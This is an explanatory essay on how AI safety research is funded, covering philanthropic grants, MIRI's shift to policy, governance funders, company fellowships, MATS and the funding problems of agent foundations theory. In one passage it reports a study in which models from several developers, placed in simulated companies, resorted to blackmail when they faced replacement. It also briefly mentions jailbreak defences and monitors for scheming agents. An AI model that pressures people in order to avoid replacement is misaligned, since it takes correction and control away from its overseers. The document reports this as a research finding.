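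An open call only brings in projects that somebody already wants to do, so a funder can wait for years if an important organisation does not exist and nobody applies to found it. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving described creating such organisations as part of its job and announced Project Tailwind, a scheme to find and fund founders. It was hurrying mainly because transformative AI might arrive within a few years. A typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who had investigated it. The largest safety grant to date, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, was made in this period.

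The technical team still plans calls for proposals. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes the team's work for trainees, lists drafting sections of future calls and handling unsolicited proposals, alongside planning new organisations and pitching neglected research. Coefficient Giving as a whole still accepted general applications in 2026, according to Manifund.

Whether an unusual theoretical proposal gets funded depends heavily on whether a grantmaker already sees its value. Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing to run one experiment. Mendel was fairly enthusiastic about formal software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, and urged Gross to plan something bigger. After several conversations, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million, and they later founded the company Theorem. Jacob Tsimerman,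 a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, received an initial $10 million for an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. An open call would probably not have produced either result so quickly.

Both cases involved subjects that the staff already found promising, and Tsimerman had one of the highest honours in mathematics. An unknown theorist has neither advantage, but under the 2025 call could at least send 300 words about a discouraged subject and expect an answer. Grantmakers who look for people to fill gaps start from their own view of what is missing, and they will rarely approach a theorist who thinks that view is mistaken.

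The size and variety of the staff therefore matter a lot. The technical team had three grant investigators in late 2025. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of seeing the value of an unfamiliar agenda, the chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.9^3$, about 27 per cent. With six investigators, it would be 47 per cent. But people who have trained in the same few places and read the same papers do not judge independently, so doubling the team with similar recruits would improve an unusual theorist's chances by much less than this. One recruit from a different tradition could help more, provided the second person who must approve the grant trusts that recruit's judgement.

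## Why other money went to governance

Donors who worry about AI also fund governance work, often because they think researchers may not learn how to align very capable AI systems before companies build them. Governments became more willing to listen to warnings about this in 2023. Laws or international agreements could slow the companies down and give researchers more time. Donors who accept this argument have a reason to fund policy work even if they care only about alignment.

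MIRI, long the main center of agent foundations research, made this argument most fully in January 2024, when it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

### Alignment may not be solved in time

MIRI had been losing faith in its own research for several years. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, then in 2017 moved its main effort to new projects that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who ran the institute, wrote that this second effort had "largely failed". MIRI began to cut back its alignment research around then and spent the next two years looking for a better plan. By the end of 2024 it had concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

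MIRI's staff also expected to run out of time. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, in nine years. On that estimate, a theoretical programme that needed fifteen years would finish too late, however good it was.

Funders could support governance without believing that theory or experiments had failed, or sharing MIRI's view that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Even a funder who put the chance of success at 70 per cent would have reason to do so, because a 30 per cent chance of failure is a large risk. Open Philanthropy took roughly this position, since it was increasing its technical grants over the same period.

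### Governments became willing to listen

Until 2023, MIRI put more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement looked large. It changed its mind because of the public response to ChatGPT and its successors. In March 2023, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. According to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In December, Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI risk by asking everyone present for their probability of doom. The sixteen guests included MIRI's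 new chief executive, Malo Bourgon.

These events show that politicians were curious, but they don't show that politicians would restrict a valuable industry. The evidence from outside the United States is stronger. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals, credits the European Union with the first binding rules aimed at the leading AI companies, and Britain with a type of government safety institute that other countries copied. None of these measures stops anyone from building more capable systems, so they are better evidence that governments will act on AI risk than that they will do what MIRI wants.

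### Rules can buy time

MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until researchers understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. An off switch requires much less agreement in advance, because a government can prepare one even if it doubts it will ever need it.

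Others, including the head of a company that would itself have to slow down, have since proposed milder slowdowns to buy time. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* discusses an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who proposes a deal with China that would set a speed limit on using AI to automate AI development and require safety tests before release.

Much governance work does not aim to delay AI development. Liability laws, security standards and audits can reduce the danger from AI systems that companies build on their present schedule, so even donors who oppose any pause can support them. This makes such work easier to fund than MIRI's governance work, which seeks a moratorium.

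### Why a theory institute put policy first

MIRI has changed course before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Its leaders have always treated theory as one possible way to get humanity safely through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and by 2023 they thought policy had a better chance. Even so, MIRI described policy efforts as very unlikely to save humanity, and every other plan it knew of as even less likely to.

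MIRI's theoretical programme, the best known in the field, shrank because the people running it lost confidence in it, although they had the money to continue. MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019, thanks largely to gifts it received in 2020 and 2021. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to finish 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. Gifts made to a research institute therefore ended up paying for communications staff and policy researchers. The new strategy put MIRI's income in doubt, because it did not know how many of the donors who had backed its alignment research would also back policy work.

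The strategy included a dissent from one colleague, who supported a short-term push on policy but thought research remained MIRI's real advantage. This colleague wanted MIRI to produce technical work that regulators could use, including theoretical frameworks based on its experience in agent foundations, and expected more from persuading AI companies than from new regulation over the next one to three years. MIRI took up part of this idea. In April 2024, Stewart announced a technical governance team, then two people, that would look for weaknesses in the companies' safety policies, advise policymakers and respond to consultations by American, European and United Nations bodies.

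### Open Philanthropy's call for governance proposals

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, approached governance much as it approached technical research, by publishing a list of the work it wanted to fund. In July 2024 it invited short proposals in six subject areas and hoped to keep the call open indefinitely.

| Subject area | What applicants could work on |
|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Tools that make rules workable, such as controls on computing power, tests of models and protection against theft |
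| Policy development | Government policies, in enough detail for officials to debate and carry out |
| Frontier company policy | What leading developers could do by choice or under orders, such as outside audits and limits that trigger a halt |
| International AI governance | Routes to agreement and cooperation between states |
| Law | Liability, antitrust and the drafting of AI legislation |
| Strategic analysis and threat modelling | How a catastrophe might happen, when transformative AI may arrive and how quickly it may then improve |

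Staff judged the short proposals mainly on whether the project had a plausible way to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe, and whether the applicant had done similar work well and showed good strategic judgement. For full proposals, they also looked closely at the cost, the scale and what might go wrong. They usually wanted to start new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and preferred researchers who worked with an established institution such as a think tank or university laboratory. More than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures had asked to hear about promising applications, though Coefficient Giving noted that each of them gave far less to the subject than it did.

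Open Philanthropy invited strategic analysis even though it has two difficulties that the funder had given as reasons for caution about agent foundations. Nobody can run a quick experiment to find out how fast AI will improve once it can do its own research, and an outsider will struggle to tell a good forecast of that from a bad one. Open Philanthropy also considered whether any likely answer would change what a government, company or funder should do, which may explain the difference. A forecast that AI will automate research in three years easily passes that test, but a better definition of agency would not obviously change anyone's policy, at least until someone had built much more on it.

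When Coefficient Giving closed the call in January 2026, it said it still expected its total spending on AI governance to grow that year.

### Funders that arrived or grew

Several other funders now give tens of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, much of it for governance. Manifund compiled the following figures up to 1 November 2026.

| Funder | What it pays for | Reported giving | Target or pledge | Applications |
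|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Work it recommends to wealthy donors, plus its own funds, one of them for frontier AI | Over $60 million for AI in 2025 | $200 million in 2026 | Occasional open calls; none open |
| Macroscopic | Preventing AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems; also animal welfare and democracy | About $30 million in 2025 | Up to $100 million in 2026, across all causes | By email, but it does not answer most proposals |
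| Astralis Foundation | AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia, including cooperation with China | Over $30 million in its first 18 months | About $100 million in 2026 | Open calls only |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Urgent gaps of many kinds | Estimated $15 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026 | None stated | No open form |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | People and young organisations, on subjects from loss of control to international agreements | No total stated | €50 million over three to seven years | Open all year |

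Manifund expects these five to give roughly $450 million in total in 2026. It has 2025 figures for only three, which come to $105 million. Much of the increase may therefore be planned but not yet given. Longview has taken down the recruitment page that contained its $200 million aim and now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Astralis reported in August that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million since January, which could include money promised but not yet paid. Most of the estimate for AISTOF is a lump sum, and individual grants account for only 9 per cent of its recorded total. Some money may also be counted twice, because these organisations advise donors and give through one another.

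Astralis Foundation is the clearest case of a governance funder. It pools money from over a dozen donors, takes none from governments or major AI companies, and supports groups such as the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. In autumn 2026, Astralis and Macroscopic invited funding applications for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Astralis expected to award about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

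Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit formerly called Polaris Ventures, lists governance as its only AI programme. Longview funds a wider range of work and more than doubled its giving between 2024 and 2025. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months.

The other two funds pay for governance alongside technical work. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, started AISTOF in 2023 to fund urgent needs quickly, and it has made more than 150 grants. The German technology investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR fund in September 2026. His pledge amounts to between €7 million and €17 million a year, depending on how long he takes to spend it. GTR asks for a proposal of one to three pages and aims to respond within 21 days. It is the only one of the five funds that people with no connection to it could apply to at any time.

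### Tallinn's priorities and SFF's 2026 round

Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind SFF, publishes a list of what he would like to support. Many of the items are ways to restrict AI: certification for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to fund good examples of what AI could do, such as healthcare technology and tools that assist human intelligence, along with safety specifications and controls built into hardware. The list does not include agent foundations, although SFF has funded some work in that area.

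SFF's main round in 2026 was its largest. According to Manifund, it recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than twice the top of SFF's estimate. The figure was $64.58 million when SFF announced the results on 30 September, and SFF has since withdrawn at least one recommendation. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation also supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, is paying $29.03 million. In 2025, Tallinn was the only funder and the round totaled $34.33 million. All of the growth came from Moskovitz, so SFF is now a less independent alternative to Coefficient Giving than it was a year ago.

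The round had three tracks, each with its own evaluators.

| Source of the recommendation | Amount in 2026 | SFF's estimate beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Track | $31.22 million | $2–4 million |
| Main Track | $13.49 million | $10–20 million |
| Fairness Track | $8.02 million | Part of the $14–28 million for the whole round |
| Simulated average of the evaluators | $10.40 million | None |

SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines the Freedom and Fairness Tracks by the values that their evaluators focus on, not by type of work. Every eligible application goes to both of these tracks and the Main Track. A theorist could get money from the Freedom Track and a campaign for new laws could get it from the Main Track, so these totals can't be used to work out how much money went to governance.

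SFF's earlier rounds give a little evidence of how much went to governance. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts that year's recommendations by subject and puts about $29 million of the $34.33 million under AI, a category that includes laboratory experiments as well as lobbying. Biosecurity came second with about $2.5 million. The 2024 round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" is easier to classify. It funded work on mechanisms built into computing hardware, the kind of control that Tallinn's list mentions. This work uses engineering for a governance purpose. SFF expected the round to distribute $4.1 million, slightly above the top of its estimate. At least $4.1 million of SFF's money in 2024 therefore went to governance in this broad sense, compared with the $103,000 it recommended for Sam Eisenstat's theory programme.

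### Advocacy can fail or backfire

A campaign for a law achieves very little if the law does not pass, and even a law that passes may only move the danger elsewhere. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the United States loses its lead and the world gains little time. For this reason, LawAI argues that any practical plan for pacing AI needs a policy on China.

MIRI replies that policy work can become useful later. Governments that reject a moratorium today may want one after a serious accident, and they will act faster if someone has already drafted the treaty and worked out how to verify compliance. This is a reasonable argument for research on verification or for an off switch. It is a weaker argument for public campaigning, since people may forget a campaign long before the accident happens.

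Weak rules could also leave the public with false confidence. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes the American, British and European bodies that test AI models as small teams that have to expand quickly. It argues that legal mandates without the right tests and comparable results create "the appearance of safety rather than the substance". It concludes that donors should pay for the missing expertise, and some of the five grants it made in the first half of 2026 did so. If it is right, governance money in 2026 may be most useful for making existing rules work.

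Advocacy can also do harm. A clumsy campaign may turn one political party against AI safety for years. In 2026, SFF's managers said they did not want to recommend work that would predictably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI, a worry that applies much more to campaigning than to mathematics. They asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. The process caused delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and some applicants whom evaluators had recommended got nothing. So governance grants are not always easier to judge than theory grants, and misjudging a campaign may do more harm than misjudging a theorem, which usually only wastes the money.

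### Who would use the extra time?

Suppose that researchers have a constant rate $\lambda$ of solving alignment in any given year, and that $t$ years remain before dangerous systems arrive. Their chance of succeeding in time is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.02 and ten years remain, the chance is about 18 per cent. Either adding ten years or doubling $\lambda$ would raise it to 33 per cent. If $\lambda$ is zero because nobody is doing the research, delay doesn't help. A campaign with a one-in-twenty chance of gaining the extra ten years adds less than one percentage point, so a donor who thought the same money could raise $\lambda$ by at least a tenth should prefer to fund research.

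MIRI's leaders would reject the last step, because they doubt that money can raise $\lambda$ by much. But if $\lambda$ is tiny and stays tiny, ten more years of the same research will not achieve much either. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment at all, and should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, who could then solve it. They would use those years mainly for biology and neuroscience. At least one funder, SFF, has put some money into this area, through a separate 2026 round of $2 million to $4 million for human self-enhancement and empowerment.

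Donors with more conventional plans can point out that the same funders often pay for both policy and research. Coefficient Giving does, and AISTOF helps fund the Alignment Project, through which UK AISI and its partners have put together £27 million for alignment research, some of it theoretical. Extra years may also be worth more than the formula implies. If Berger is right that research becomes more productive as models improve, $\lambda$ rises over time, and a year gained just before the most dangerous systems arrive is worth more than a year today.

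The formula also wrongly treats speed and time as interchangeable for slow theory. Ten more laboratories can run ten times as many experiments this year, but ten more theorists may not find the right definition of agency ten times as fast if each idea depends on the one before it. Slow theory would therefore gain more from a delay than most experimental work would, if someone keeps paying the theorists. MIRI said in January 2024 that it would keep supporting some alignment research, but its agent foundations team left later that year.

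## What AI companies pay for through fellowships and joint funds

AI companies also pay outsiders to work on alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI run fellowships that last a few months, and several companies have contributed to joint funds with one another or with foundations. Most of the research the companies have funded this way is experimental, largely because of how they choose projects.

### Anthropic's programmes

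Anthropic started its Fellows Program in March 2025 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. It mainly wanted mid-career technical professionals who were interested in safety research but unsure how to move into it. Fellows would spend six months on a project with an Anthropic mentor and ideally finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

According to Anthropic, more than 200 people had taken part in its four-month fellowship by autumn 2026. Over 65 per cent of fellows had published work from it, and over 35 per cent of those in past cohorts had joined Anthropic to work on safety full time. In an advertisement from early 2026, Anthropic gave higher figures: over 80 per cent had produced papers and over 40 per cent had received full-time offers. The lower figures do not necessarily mean the programme has become less successful, since some people turn down offers and the newest fellows have had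 little time to publish.

The advertisement offered fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. At those rates, one fellowship would cost about $127,000 and 200 would cost about $25 million, not counting the mentors' time. The true total may be quite different because the terms have changed since the pilot.

The Anthropic fellowship now extends beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for people starting in January 2027: safety, security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and machine-learning systems and performance. Companies also use the last two kinds of work to make their models more capable.

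Anthropic has also begun to recruit people who might otherwise do theory. In *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, it offers philosophers, economists, lawyers and others $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. Fellows will apply Anthropic's model Claude to open problems in their fields and write tests and training tasks for it. A philosopher might build hard cases in ethics or in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. Agent foundations needs similar skills, but the fellowship aims to make Claude reason better. Anthropic has a separate Residency for professors in quantitative subjects, company founders and senior engineers, who work on problems that its own researchers have outlined.

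### OpenAI's fellowship and the grants before it

In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for outside research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the internal team behind the grants, also called Superalignment, 20 per cent of its computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* recounts. Leike is now a potential mentor for Anthropic's fellows.

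OpenAI (2026) announced its current fellowship in April 2026, two months after disbanding another alignment team. The first fellows began in September and will finish in February 2027. OpenAI asked for work on subjects such as safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse, and was especially interested in "empirically grounded" research. Each fellow has to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

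| Programme | Length | Pay | Research support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in early 2026 | About $15,000 a month for computing |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | 4 months | $100,000–167,000 in total | Leading Claude models and internal testing tools |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–500,000 a year, pro rata | Leading models and a computing budget |
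| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | A monthly stipend | Computing support and credits to use OpenAI's models, but no access to internal systems |

Google DeepMind also supports outside researchers by supplying mentors to MATS, an independent training programme, and helping to fund a 2026 call for research on the safety of interacting AI agents.

### How a fellowship selects its topics

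A mathematician who wants to know what it means for an AI system to have a goal has to fit Anthropic's research priorities to join its main fellowship. In early 2026 these were supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, robustness and control, models deliberately made misaligned for study, interpretability, and the welfare of AI systems. She also has to be fluent in Python and pass technical assessments.

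If she is accepted, Anthropic's mentors pitch projects to her, and she chooses one and develops it with the mentor. Mentors will naturally propose questions they care about and know how to supervise. She can reshape a project somewhat, but she could hardly turn a study of how models behave into a search for a definition.

A fellow has about 17 weeks to produce something publishable. An experimenter can plan for that deadline and may be able to publish even a negative result. A theorist who spends those four months finding that a definition doesn't work will often have only notes. A five-year theoretical programme would take fifteen of these fellowships in a row, each expected to produce a paper.

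The benefits also suit experimenters, because four months of computing money comes to about $60,000, which pays for many tests on models. The mathematician could use some of it to have AI systems search for proofs, but only once she had a precise statement to prove.

Anthropic showcases five projects in some detail, and all five are experimental, as one would expect from this process. In one, fellows built AI agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts. Another gave researchers a free tool for tracing some of the steps a model takes towards an answer. A third tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where models from several developers resorted to blackmail and other harmful acts when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals.

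The project on subliminal learning comes closest to theory. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers develops the same preference, provided both started from the same base model. The paper includes a proof that, under certain conditions, training such a student to imitate the teacher on any data moves it closer to the teacher. The theorem explains an experimental result that also supplied the precise question to answer, so the work fits into a few months much more easily than open-ended theory would.

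Anthropic chose these examples from several cohorts, and well over 100 fellows have published work, so the rest may include more theoretical work. But Anthropic describes the fellowship as four months on "empirical research questions", so any purely theoretical project would be an exception.

### MATS and the decline of its theory share

MATS began as the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program. In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, its organisers said they hoped that a strong community of alignment theorists, sharing housing and offices, would help new ideas develop. The 17 mentors named in *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* included the theorists John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Nate Soares, as well as experimenters.

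By the winter of 2023–24, Kosoy was still a mentor, but the balance had shifted toward interpretability, the subject of 52 per cent of the scholars' presentations according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. MATS staff thought this share was too high and planned to reduce it, partly by supporting mentors in AI governance.

In summer 2024, MATS had about 40 mentors. A MATS presentation lists 32 people under interpretability, oversight and control, or evaluations. At least four other mentors worked on governance, which leaves at most roughly four more, including any theorists. Some of the interpretability mentors did fairly theoretical work, including Jake Mendel, who later became a grantmaker.

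The papers from that cohort lean the same way. Of the first 15 that MATS lists, 14 report experiments and one is purely theoretical. The theoretical paper extends a mathematical model of decision-making to agents that reason about one another's beliefs, and proves that certain equilibria exist. A few of the other 14 combine theory and experiment. For example, one team worked out how small neural networks perform a mathematical operation and turned the explanation into a proof of how accurate the networks are. For 45 per cent of the networks they trained, the proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy. A list of papers probably understates theory, since an unfinished theoretical project is less likely to become a paper within a year or so, but the count is still very lopsided for a programme named after alignment theory.

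MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a much larger programme, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Theory is now one of seven tracks, alongside empirical research, governance, forecasting, security, biosecurity and founding organisations. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, supervises a stream in agent foundations and looks for people who are good at both philosophy and mathematics. ARC runs another stream, on mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Theory's share of mentors had fallen by 2024, but the number of theorists may not have fallen, because the programme has grown so much since 2022.

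MATS is also better suited to slow work than a company fellowship is, because fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding after the first 10 to 12 weeks. In recent cohorts, about 80 per cent of those who applied got it. The extension is still short for agent foundations research, but it gives fellows time to abandon a bad definition and try another.

The companies influence MATS too. Anthropic runs the pitch session that opens its "megastream", a large group of mentors who do experimental research. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere propose projects, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before they state their preferences. Whoever pitched a project usually becomes its main mentor and makes the important decisions. Fellows in the megastream choose topics much as Anthropic's own fellows do, although more organisations take part.

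Philanthropists also have influence. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records about $1 million for the second MATS cohort alone. In winter 2023–24, the number of scholars MATS could take depended partly on how much its funders liked the mentors. MATS would have had more trouble supporting a theorist who convinced no large funder, even if its staff were keen.

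### What the companies offer, and what they get

Company fellowships can offer four months of close guidance from researchers who work on the leading models, which few philanthropists can provide. They can also pay more. Anthropic's stipend works out at about $16,700 a month, while *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers $5,000 plus housing and meals. And companies can put the results to use. One early fellow devised a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic made the method a key part of its safeguards, whereas an independent researcher would have had to persuade the company to try it.

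Access to models is a weaker argument for company programmes, because a philanthropist could buy most of the same access for a grantee. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's fellows cannot use its internal systems. Of the four company programmes, only Anthropic's two newer and better-paid ones advertise work with its leading models as a benefit.

Critics can reply that the companies are buying research they want anyway, along with a four-month trial of possible employees. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there. Anthropic is open about choosing projects that match its priorities, and a company has good reason to do so, but many such projects together can shift the direction of a small field. The staff of MATS worried that their own program might do this by accident if it backed too many mentors with one style of research.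 It had about 60 scholars when they estimated that the whole field had around 500 technical researchers. Anthropic's 200 fellows equal 40 per cent of that estimate, although the field has grown since.

MATS tries to limit the danger by asking whether a mentor already has many other ways to find researchers, and whether an unusual agenda might change how the field thinks. A company recruiting for its own research has much less reason to consider either question.

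How many researchers theory loses to these fellowships depends on what the fellows would have done otherwise. Theory loses someone if a mathematician who would have joined Demski's stream takes a Residency at $29,000 a month or more, but not if a software engineer leaves an ordinary technology company to study jailbreaks. When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 scholars, 24 per cent said they would otherwise have done alignment research on their own, and 21 per cent said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment. So at least one comparable programme drew in existing researchers as well as newcomers, though the survey did not separate theorists from experimenters.

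### Joint funds

A joint fund could in principle support work that no single company needs. The AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum set up in late 2023, had over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic has probably spent more than twice that on its fellows.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The fund had asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and tests of AI agents. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio to test whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Judging by their titles, none of the 11 projects appears to be theoretical alignment research. The outside organisation that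 managed the fund announced in 2025 that it was closing. The Forum has since run the fund directly and reserved the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and concluded that the fund was winding down.

The 2026 call on interacting AI agents has a broader aim. Its organisers expect millions of agents, owned by different people and companies, to deal with one another online. Each agent could be safe by itself while the whole system fails, much as careful drivers can still cause a traffic jam. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced up to $10 million in total from the partners, including ARIA, a British government research agency. The partners expect the market to solve some of these problems and want to fund work on the ones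 it would miss.

The four topics are realistic test environments, ways to monitor large populations of agents, ways to strengthen the systems through which agents prove their identity and make commitments, and how abilities and failures emerge in networks of agents. The last is the most open to mathematical work. Applications closed in August, and the partners had not announced any awards by 1 November.

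Companies do pay for some theory through joint funds, since OpenAI and Anthropic both contribute to the UK's Alignment Project.

### Promises and payments

The largest sums connected to AI companies are mostly promises so far. The biggest come from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

| Source | Promised or planned | Known to have reached recipients |
|---|---|---|
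| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Most of it, in 2024 and 2025 |
| Call on interacting agents | Up to $10 million | No awards announced by 1 November 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million being finalised in June 2026 | No list of grants by 1 November 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | $815 million in seven commitments | Nearly $200 million by late September 2026 |
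| Nvidia, for safety and security research in the UK | Computing valued at $250 million over five years, announced in October 2026 | No figure yet |

The Foundation uses "AI resilience" to cover protection against biological and cyber attacks, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of the models themselves. Manifund expects about $250 million of relevant giving from the Foundation in 2026, but it is unclear how much of that will go to alignment research. Outsiders cannot apply. In July the Foundation hired Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences and so knows how to fund academics. It also advertised for a director of a programme in formal methods, such as software verification, which could have suited theorists with well-defined problems. It later took the advertisement down, perhaps because it had filled the post.

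Anthropic's employees may also become a large source of money. Dario Amodei wrote in early 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which Anthropic would match. But the shares can't fund research until somebody sells them and picks a recipient. Many donors will choose global health, animal welfare or other causes, and some charities may not want the money. Astralis Foundation refuses donations from employees of the major AI companies.

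Unlike a fellowship, a personal donation does not have to serve the company's research plans, so an employee who believes in agent foundations can pay for it. Even a small share of these large pledges would matter in such a small field. If staff gave $1 billion over ten years and 1 per cent of it went to slow theory, the field would get $1 million a year, a little under a fifth of what MIRI spent in its lowest-spending year between 2019 and 2023.

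## The case that slow theory has lost its support

MIRI funded an agent foundations team until the end of June 2024. It announced the team's departure about two weeks beforehand, in its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team, but both had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results in the time left. The members, including Scott Garrabrant, would continue as independent researchers.

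MIRI's leaders had looked for ways to keep the team. They considered giving it a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group that could spend only money donors had earmarked for it, but decided that parting was better. One outside supporter drafted an open letter against the decision, then dropped it after talking to the researchers. The supporter now thought the researchers would be better off at their own institution, where they could raise money and set their own agenda, than at one that had lost hope in their work. But the team had not yet agreed on a leader or an agenda, and another reader asked how Garrabrant and his colleagues would support themselves.

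### How one of them has made a living

Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, had been on the team full time since 2017. In August 2024 he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no grant, as he explained in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). He had lost much of that year's research time to MIRI's deliberations and then to applications. He opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters pay monthly, because he preferred that to having to "justify my work regularly in grant applications".

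Demski planned to keep working on a problem called tiling agents. A safety constraint on an AI system that can rewrite its own code "tiles" if the system will keep the constraint through every change it chooses to make. If the constraint doesn't tile, the developers are effectively working against their own system, since they must never give it a chance to remove the constraint.

Tiling is easy to prove for a system that knows exactly what its future self will do in every situation, but such a system doesn't need to trust its future self. The useful case is more like trusting a chess program to win without being able to predict its moves. This requires a system to assign probabilities to facts that it could work out but hasn't yet, and MIRI's theory of logical induction shows how it could. Sam Eisenstat has used that theory to prove a limited tiling result, and Demski believed he was close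 to a better one. He also admitted that researchers could solve this whole part of the problem and still learn little about when people can trust AI systems. A funder might therefore pay for a correct and complete theorem that nobody can use yet.

Demski asked for $144,000 for 2025 in *Understanding Trust*, a request he wrote for the donation site Manifund. This covered health insurance for two people and pay of $60 an hour, 60 per cent of what he could earn elsewhere. SFF had given him a $10,000 advance and then turned down his full application. He had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in the summer but had no definite answer when he drafted the December request. Patreon brought in about $2,000 a month, a sixth of what he needed.

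A private donor then promised $100,000. Finding a good way to transfer the money took about six months and some legal fees, and it eventually went through Manifund.

Demski secured funding for 2025 and 2026, and in January 2026 he began raising money for 2027, according to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026). In 2025 he taught four students, two of whom became co-authors of a paper on tiling. That paper assumed that an agent knows exactly which of its actions will modify it and how. A second paper allowed any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. Demski called it "an incremental improvement", which is a fair result for a year of this kind of research but may not impress a grantmaker.

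So Demski has been able to continue, but he has to raise money again every year or two. The MATS page *Abram Demski* now lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network. It is harder to tell who pays the others, including Garrabrant.

### What AFFINE has to work with

In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for its work on algorithm design. About two-thirds of the total came from the three evaluators on the Freedom Track. Together, the two grants would fund one researcher at Demski's rate for about 20 months.

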